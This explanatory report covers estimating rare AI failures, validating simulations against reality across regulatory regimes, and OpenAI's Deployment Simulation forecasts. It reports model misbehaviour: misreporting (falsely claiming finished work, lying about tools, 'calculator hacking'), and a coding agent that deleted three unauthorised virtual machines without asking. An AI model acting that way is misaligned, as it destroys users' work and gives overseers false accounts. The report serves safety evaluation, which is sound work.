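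Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including a developer's record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion, she should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last four AI systems all proved safe, the probability that the fifth will be safe is 5/6, provided it is like the others. Adding this record to a test without failures helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it isn't enough to support claims of one failure in a billion hours.

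Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate this low to within 20 per cent, the company would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

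Testing a coding agent takes much less time, because its developer can run many copies at once. If each task takes ten minutes and costs a dollar, 10,000 copies can finish three million tasks in 50 hours for three million dollars. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a billion would require three billion tasks without a failure, which would take nearly six years and cost three billion dollars. The tasks also have to be realistic and different from one another, which may be harder to arrange than the computing. The same arithmetic limits what OpenAI's Deployment Simulation can detect.

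### Estimating failures too rare to count

Importance sampling is a statistical method for measuring rare events without waiting for them. The developer alters the agent so that it fails much more often, then runs the altered agent. To correct for the alteration, she weights each failure by the probability of that exact run under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. Her estimate of the original failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. The estimate is right on average, provided the altered agent can produce every failure that the original can.

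Weighting the results from an altered agent can still give a badly wrong estimate. For example, the original agent might overwrite a file once in a million runs and empty a folder nine times in a million, so that it deletes data ten times in a million runs. The altered agent overwrites a file in 10 per cent of runs but empties a folder only once in a million. In 1,000 runs of the altered agent, the developer will see about 100 overwritten files and almost certainly no emptied folders. She will then estimate the original agent's rate of data deletion at about one in a million, which is ten times too low. If an emptied folder did turn up, its large weight would make the estimate about 900 times too high.

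In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by retraining a copy of the language model. The training rewards steps towards the failure, with a penalty for relying on just a few ways of failing. The reward doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting something, the training could reward just the delete command.

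Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than running the original and counting, even with training included. With 128 runs per estimate on a small language model, GPT-2, 95 per cent of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for so few runs, but the language models were small (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters). Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer cannot use the weights she sees to prove that she has covered the failures she hasn't seen.

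Reichherzer and colleagues use extrapolation instead. Their method, ALE, needs two versions of a language model, *M* from before some safety training and *N* from after it. For each possible next token, the method calculates how much the training changed the logarithm of its probability, and pushes that change into reverse by an adjustable amount *α*:

log *p*_α = log *p*_M + *α*(log *p*_M − log *p*_N) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

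Setting *α* to −1 gives the safer version, 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values give versions that should fail more often than either. The developer picks a value at which many but not all runs fail, and counts the failures. She also calculates how quickly the probability of each observed failure changes with *α*. The average of these figures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so she can draw a straight line back to *α* = −1 and read off the rate for the safer version.

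In the first example, a language model writes code to compare two secret passwords, and it fails if it uses an ordinary comparison whose running time could leak information. Two thousand runs of the safer version typically contain no failures. At *α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. Across 41 test cases, with failure rates down to about one in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by counting failures directly.

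ALE's worst errors came on longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same runs did much worse in some of these cases, with one estimate nearly 80 times too low, because the altered version rarely produced the failures that the safer version did. Importance sampling was more accurate than ALE when the altered version reproduced nearly all the failures. A developer can't tell in advance which situation she is in, because Reichherzer and colleagues measured this coverage against known failures of the safer version. She can still treat disagreement between the two methods as a warning that an estimate may be wrong.

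ALE also assumes that the line stays straight between the versions that fail often and the one that rarely does, and nobody can check this without measuring the rare rate directly. The method requires full access to the token probabilities of both versions, which outside auditors of a commercial product may not have. The evidence so far comes from one eight-billion-parameter language model writing short pieces of code.

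*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the original language model instead of an altered version. The method pauses periodically and spends more of the remaining runs on the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal activity, so it depends on that activity giving some early sign of the failure.

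The estimates by Yang and colleagues and by Reichherzer and colleagues are for fixed prompts, so they help with repeats of one case. The company needs a failure rate across everything its customers might ask. Importance sampling can also search for dangerous prompts, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest failures the search often finds no such prompts, so the estimate falls to zero.

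A developer could also extrapolate from the worst prompts found so far. Yang and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that uses a similar approach to forecast how the risk grows as a language model receives more requests. Where token probabilities let her calculate it, the developer could measure each prompt's probability of causing a deletion and see how the highest value rises as she adds prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has a one in ten million chance of causing a deletion, the worst of 1,000 has one in a million and the worst of 10,000 has one in 100,000, she might expect the worst of a million to have about one in 1,000. This would tell her something about failures she has never seen, but only if the trend continues. It may not continue if her 10,000 prompts leave out some kind of request, or if a customer tries to cause a deletion.

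## How engineers and regulators check a simulation against reality

Engineers must compare a simulation with measurements of the real system to find out how accurate it is. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft have rules for this comparison and for how much weight the simulation can be given afterwards.

### Credibility assessment for medical devices

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (short for verification and validation), a standard for judging whether a computer model of a medical device is good enough to rely on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether devices may go on sale, recognises the standard and draws on it in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

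The assessment starts with a question about the device, usually about an aspect of its performance that matters for safety or effectiveness, according to *In silico trials*. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* gives two examples, about the metal plates that surgeons fix to broken ribs. One is whether a design change, such as a different number of screw holes, makes a plate perform worse than the existing design in a standard bending test. The other is whether the model can predict how a new shape, a pre-curved plate with eight holes, will perform.

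The manufacturer then states the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering the question. The model might replace the bending test, or it might be used only to select which plates to bend. This step makes adequacy for purpose part of the procedure. The curved plate is a harder case for the rib model than the extra hole, because its shape is further from anything already tested.

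Model risk, which comes next, is the possibility that relying on the model leads to a bad outcome, such as harm to a patient. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* divides it into model influence, which is how much the model counts in the decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is what could happen if the decision is wrong. If a laboratory will test the finished plate by bending it anyway, the model has little influence and an error in it will probably do no harm, but without that test the same error could reach patients.

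The higher the model risk, the stronger the evidence has to be. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* reports that V&V 40 divides this evidence into 23 credibility factors. For each factor, the manufacturer chooses a level of rigour that fits the risk. Some factors concern verification. For example, a program that calculates stresses in a plate divides the plate into small pieces, and the engineer has to check that using smaller pieces would not change the result much. Other factors concern validation, such as how many samples the laboratory tested and how closely the calculated results matched the measured ones.

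The last group of factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists under "applicability", covers how much the validation tests differ from the context of use. If the rib model predicts the bending of flat plates to within 2 per cent, that is strong evidence about flat plates, but the manufacturer still has to explain why it also counts for curved ones. V&V 40 therefore uses the applicability factors to address the transfer assumption.

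Finally, the manufacturer compares the evidence with the goals it set. If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer can improve the model, collect more measurements, narrow the context of use, or add a physical test to rely less on the model. FDA staff then judge the model as part of the whole application.

V&V 40 doesn't specify how accurate a model must be, so two manufacturers could choose different levels of rigour for similar devices. But a manufacturer can ask the FDA to comment on its plan before running the tests, which makes it harder to relax its goals after seeing the results.

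The FDA's advice covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It therefore would not cover a simulated patient played by a language model.

### A worked example: a heart pump

*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* applies V&V 40 to a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. These pumps treat severe heart failure. The pump changes the flow inside the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and blood that stagnates there can clot.

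The researchers wanted to predict the average and peak flow through the pump and into the aorta, the main artery out of the heart. They first checked the calculation and estimated that dividing the ventricle into finite pieces caused an error of less than 3.3 per cent. Then they varied the inputs and found that the heart rate, the share of its blood that the ventricle pushes out at each beat, and the pump's performance curve affected the results most.

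The researchers ran six experiments on a laboratory rig that imitates the heart and circulation, and compared the measured flows with the model's. Some of the experiments used extreme operating conditions, where the model was less accurate than in the middle of the range. The simulations took more than 100 years of processor time, which a supercomputer completed in about three weeks.

The loss of accuracy at the extremes matters because safety questions often concern them, and a single figure for average accuracy would have hidden it. The rig is also a model of a patient, so the six experiments compared the simulation with the rig but did not test how well the rig represents a living heart. The FDA's guidance allows for this by also recognising comparisons with measurements from living subjects and with data from groups of patients.

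### Automated driving

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426) allow a manufacturer to use simulations, track tests and drives in real traffic, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". A national type-approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and may skip only those that are irrelevant to where the vehicle will operate.

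In the tests, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, including while another vehicle drives close beside it. It has to avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and stop safely behind a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The authority picks the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so the manufacturer can't prepare for just one version of each test. Physical tests can mislead too. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

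Simulation is most useful for conditions that nobody tests physically but in which the manufacturer still has to show that the vehicle is safe. Before the results count, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible by comparing simulated and real values, such as positions, speeds and the moment the brakes come on, and justifying the difference it will tolerate. It also estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, works out how much this could change the results, and adds safety margins to match. If part of the simulation is random, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

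A harder requirement to meet is that the manufacturer validate its simulation on enough scenarios that the simulation "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". As with the braking cart, no finite set of comparisons can guarantee this, so the authority has to judge whether the scenarios are varied enough. It can also order physical tests of the complete simulation.

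After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and show in a yearly report that the vehicles are performing consistently with the assessment made before they went on sale. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added scenarios for cars that park themselves, with obstacles behind bends and on ramps, but did not change the rule about simulation.

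The United Nations approved two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation and the other is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise each other's approvals (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The global regulation is already established but takes effect only through national law. The United States, for instance, is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of it, according to the road-safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

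The UN Regulation is still a draft. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. More than one-fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

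The UN rules also call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible, but they differ from the EU's in emphasis. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which even the tests an assessor uses to confirm the manufacturer's claims could be virtual, if they stay within what the simulation can represent.

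This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, since a fixed list of tests may miss a new kind of failure. But it relies more on the assessor, who has to find any weak points in a long argument written by people who know the vehicle much better.

Engineers are also developing shared ways to check the simulations. In October 2026, the international standards body ISO published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving (ISO, 2026). It covers open-loop tests, in which the rest of the traffic is a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the traffic reacts to the automated car. The type of test can change the result. If the automated car brakes unexpectedly, a recorded car behind it will drive straight through it, whereas a simulated driver might brake in time. A closed-loop test is more realistic only if the simulated drivers react as real ones do.

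### Aircraft

The US rules for large passenger aircraft set a separate condition on the use of simulation for each kind of claim, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a manufacturer has met it.

An aircraft manufacturer must show how an aircraft flies by testing one of that type or by using calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". It may use structural analysis to show strength only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it must test a real structure under load. It can replace a seat's crash test with an analysis based on crash tests of a similar seat. All three calculations extend physical results to a similar case, and the manufacturer must show that the case is similar enough.

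FAA rules require a manufacturer to show that everyone on a full aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats can get out within 90 seconds. The manufacturer must demonstrate this with real people unless the FAA finds that a combination of analysis and testing would give equivalent data.

A new aircraft type also has to be test-flown before airlines can use it. Besides tests of particular requirements, the FAA requires at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aircraft and its equipment work reliably, or 300 hours if it has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certified aircraft. These flights can expose faults that nobody thought to include in a model.

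| Regime | What simulation may replace | Physical evidence that remains | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Some tests, depending on the context of use and the risk | Measurements that validate the model for that use | FDA |
| EU automated vehicles | Tests of conditions beyond the required minimum | Track and road tests that the authority conducts or witnesses | National type-approval authority |
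| UN draft Regulation | Some confirmatory tests, within the simulation's scope | Track tests and real-world trials | National type-approval authority |
| US large aircraft | Tests of cases close to ones already tested | Flight tests, and load tests of unfamiliar structures | FAA |

All four regimes allow simulation to reduce physical testing, but none lets a manufacturer rely on a simulation that nobody has compared with measurements.

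### Ariane 5 and Starliner

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement.

The unit's software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it, which had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that holds only values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

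The engineers had simulated the flight many times, but with software in place of the real unit. They did this partly because they considered the unit already qualified by its own tests and partly because the simulator's electronics could not send it precise enough signals. The replacement software didn't contain the fault. The first condition of the transfer assumption therefore failed, because the simulated system differed from the one that flew.

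The unit's own tests used the real software, but nobody ran them with Ariane 5's trajectory, which was missing from the unit's specification. The tests failed the second condition because their surroundings did not match those of the flight. After the accident, investigators ran the software on a computer with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure. So a simulation could have revealed the fault before launch, and one run would have been enough because the same trajectory always led to the same error.

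The board recommended complete tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible. Engineers use the term "hardware-in-the-loop" for a simulation that includes real components. Singh and colleagues point out that such a simulation gives evidence about real code, devices and timing, but can't establish how a system will behave in the field unless the simulated conditions cover those the system will meet there.

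Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts, made its first orbital flight without a crew on 20 December 2019. It set its clock from the rocket but read the time too early, so the clock was wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule acted as if it were later in the mission and missed the engine burn that should have put it in orbit. Controllers got it into orbit, but it had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station, and it landed two days later.

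Boeing had tested the mission in sections. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, told reporters in February 2020 that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. He also acknowledged that a combined test with the rocket's maker that ran as far as the orbital burn would have exposed the error. The third condition failed here because the tests were not varied enough to include the transitions between phases, and repeating each section more times would not have fixed that.

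Engineers then searched the software for other faults and found one in the sequence for discarding the service module, the part of the spacecraft that carries most of its engines. The fault could have made the module strike the capsule after separation, and they corrected it before the landing. Boeing had tested that sequence with an emulator instead of the real engine controller, so the first condition had failed, as it had with Ariane 5.

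A joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. These included running an end-to-end test before each flight, with as much of the flight hardware as possible.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

The rules above help people decide whether to trust a simulation. Another approach is to assume that the simulation is somewhat wrong and use real trials to correct its results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this approach, which uses a few real measurements to correct a large number of easily generated predictions.

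To use it, a tester runs *N* simulated cases. For a further *n* cases, chosen at random from the same conditions of use, she runs both the simulation and the real system. Let *fᵢ* be 1 if the simulation fails in case *i* and 0 if it passes, and let *yᵢ* be the same for the real system. The corrected failure rate is

(average of *f* over the *N* simulated cases) + (average of *yᵢ* − *fᵢ* over the *n* paired cases).

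The first average is the simulation's answer. The second estimates how far that answer is wrong. The sum is right on average even if the simulation is poor, as long as the pairs represent real use. Its 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*V*(*f*)/*N* + *V*(*y* − *f*)/*n*),

where *V* stands for the variance.

Suppose a robot fails in 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 cases tested both in simulation and in reality, the simulated robot fails in two, and the real robot fails in those two and three more.

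1. The correction is 3/100, so the corrected failure rate is 2 + 3 = 5 per cent.
2. The variance of *f* is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Divided by 10,000, it is about 0.000002.
3. The difference *y* − *f* is 1 in three cases and 0 in the other 97, so its variance is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Divided by 100, it is 0.000291.
4. The margin is 1.96 × √0.000293, or about 3.4 percentage points.

The real trials alone also give a failure rate of 5 per cent, because the robot failed in five of the 100 cases, but their margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 4.3 points. The simulation narrows the margin because it predicted two of the five failures, so only the other three add much uncertainty. Without the simulation, the tester would need about 160 real trials for the same margin.

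Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so a million simulated runs instead of 10,000 would barely change the margin. The simulation needs to fail in the same cases as the real robot, not just at the same overall rate. The simulation in the last row of the table also fails twice in 100 cases, but never when the real robot does.

| Evidence | Both fail | Only simulation fails | Only reality fails | Estimate | Margin |
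|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real trials alone | – | – | – | 5% | 4.3 points |
| Simulation anticipates two real failures | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5% | 3.4 points |
| Simulation anticipates none | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5% | 5.2 points |

In the last row, using the simulation gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. A later version of the method avoids this by weighting the simulation according to how well it agrees with the real trials. If it doesn't agree at all, its weight is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials.

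Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They tested two kinds of learned control policy on various objects and starting positions, using many runs in a physics simulator and a few paired trials on real hardware. They calculated their margins without assuming that the results follow a bell curve, an assumption that can fail badly with few trials. The simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for a similar margin by more than 20 to 25 per cent. This helps when a person has to reset the objects after every trial, but most of the real trials were still necessary.

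The saving disappears when failures are very rare. If simulation and reality agreed in all 100 pairs, the second variance would be zero and the formula would give a margin of about 0.3 points. That margin would be far too narrow, because by the rule of three, the simulation could still miss failures in up to 3 per cent of cases.

The company with the coding agent could collect pairs from a small pilot, in which volunteers keep backups and the company repeats each of their requests in the sandbox. To support its claim of fewer than one deletion in 1,000 tasks, it would need about 3,000 pilot tasks in which the sandbox missed no deletions. It would need about the same number of tasks without a sandbox.

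## How well simulated deployments of language models have predicted real ones

A company with a product already in use can draw realistic test cases from its records of customer requests, without running a pilot. OpenAI tests a new language model before release by having it answer messages that people sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. The results show how well the transfer assumption held for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

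### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of the messages that users recently sent to its current language model, after removing account details and other identifying information.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards everything that came later.
3. The new language model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model then grades each reply for every known kind, following fixed instructions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
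5. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates.

Real people wrote all the user messages, so nobody has to imitate users, and the new language model has few clues that it is being tested. But the method simulates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

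The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Others were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The main study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its language models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. It also excluded the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's language models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It left out conversations with attached files because the software couldn't process them. The main results therefore cover ordinary chat and leave out most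 of what a coding agent does.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The method did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses real prompts that made earlier language models misbehave, did so in 7.

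In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the older test seven, but this gap somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any of the four language models and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the older test seven. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed by less, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine. A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

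The forecasts also gave rates, and across 60 comparisons the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that they lay exactly on a straight line. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

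The table shows six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

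The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which a language model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### The preregistered tests

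Before looking at any real data for GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and how they would score them. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict better than the previous rate. For each kind of misbehaviour, the penalty for a forecast *p* when the real rate turns out to be *q* is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. They subtracted the previous rate's penalty from the simulation's and averaged the differences over the 20 kinds. The average came out slightly in favour of the previous rate. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the hypothesis.

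This doesn't show that the simulation is useless, because so few kinds of misbehaviour decided the result that the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage. The penalty gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and three kinds account for over nine-tenths of the net difference. The simulation did much worse at predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better at predicting lying about tools. It had the smaller penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, little better than chance.

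A second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than the Challenging Prompts test. The strength of the evidence for this depends on the version of the forecasts.

| Version of the forecasts | *p* against the previous rate | *p* against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after a pipeline update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
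| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4 came out, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. They didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them. But customers had already been using GPT-5.4 for over a month, so the new forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release it. The forecasts made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

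The last row reflects two mistakes that the researchers found after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. One was an error in calculating the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better by comparison. The researchers registered their plan and published every version, so readers can judge this for themselves.

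### Why the surroundings caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new language model about different things, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own real conversations. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

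- *A*, the forecast, with GPT-5.4 answering messages sent to GPT-5.2
- *B*, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own conversations in the simulation
- *C*, the real rate.

The whole error is then a product of two factors:

*C*/*A* = (*C*/*B*) × (*B*/*A*).

*A* and *B* use the same language model and simulation, so *B*/*A* measures the effect of the conversations. *B* and *C* use the same language model and mix of conversations, so *C*/*B* measures the effect of the surroundings. If *A* is 10, *B* is 12 and *C* is 24, the conversations account for a factor of 1.2 and the surroundings for a factor of 2. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

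The largest errors came mostly from the surroundings. With perfect surroundings, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The conversations therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves customers, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may no longer return what it did during the original conversation.

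The surroundings matter most, which is encouraging because a developer can measure the error they cause before release. She replays the current language model on its own conversations and compares the result with the real rate, which she already knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports such a check, in which the surroundings typically caused an error of a factor of 1.2.

The same document compares simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new language models, to predict how the new model's behaviour will differ. If the simulation halves the rate of some behaviour in both models, the predicted relative change will still be correct. But a simulation can distort one model's behaviour more than the other's, especially if only one of them tends to misuse a tool.

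OpenAI does not yet have a long record of checked forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) also included forecasts, and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It says it will prioritize such checks in future.

The mix of conversations still affects how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under the same model than between releases. OpenAI also updated its models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' conversations may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

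### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and their results depend on files and servers outside the conversation. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased agent act on the real systems, so it has another language model write the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex.

An unaided language model is not very good at imitating tools, so they gave it four kinds of help:

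- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the original result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands for real
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To test the result, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5 per cent when it had all four kinds. Perfect imitation would give 50 per cent. They had alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the 49.5 per cent result wasn't simply due to an untuned judge.

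A better judge might still tell the endings apart, as the formula for the best judge implies. The original session also helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent unexpectedly reorganises a customer's database, the simulator has to produce responses that the original session doesn't contain, and developers would most like it to be accurate in cases like this.

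A comparison of misbehaviour rates is better evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but not the real rates needed to check them.

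Simulated deployments can still reveal dangerous behaviour. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. In one case from simulated internal traffic, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers imitated in software). It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work might have been lost. The case gives the developer a specific behaviour to fix, though it doesn't show how often that behaviour would occur.

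### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. Readers have to trust the company's sampling, its graders and the rates it reports for the real deployment.

WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute for OpenAI's own recent data. Its users got free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer language models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's data. When used to predict which of two language models would misbehave less, WildChat gave the right answer about 64 per cent of the time.

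A companion study of five language models, Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates measured on WildChat conversations and the real ones. About 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the real rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

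Predictions based on WildChat conversations had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, as for the other kinds. This is not surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and hardly any involved long tasks with tools. A company that wants to release a coding agent therefore can't rely on WildChat alone to predict how the agent will behave.

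A language model's written reasoning can show whether a false statement was deliberate, but outside auditors usually can't see it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for hidden uncertainty, where grading depends on what the language model was unsure about.

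An auditor could also use WildChat to test other companies' language models, but couldn't tell how accurate the results were, because Sheahan and Carroll measured WildChat's accuracy against OpenAI's private data and the conversations came from OpenAI's older language models. Other companies would have to make the same comparison with their own data.

### When a language model plays the user

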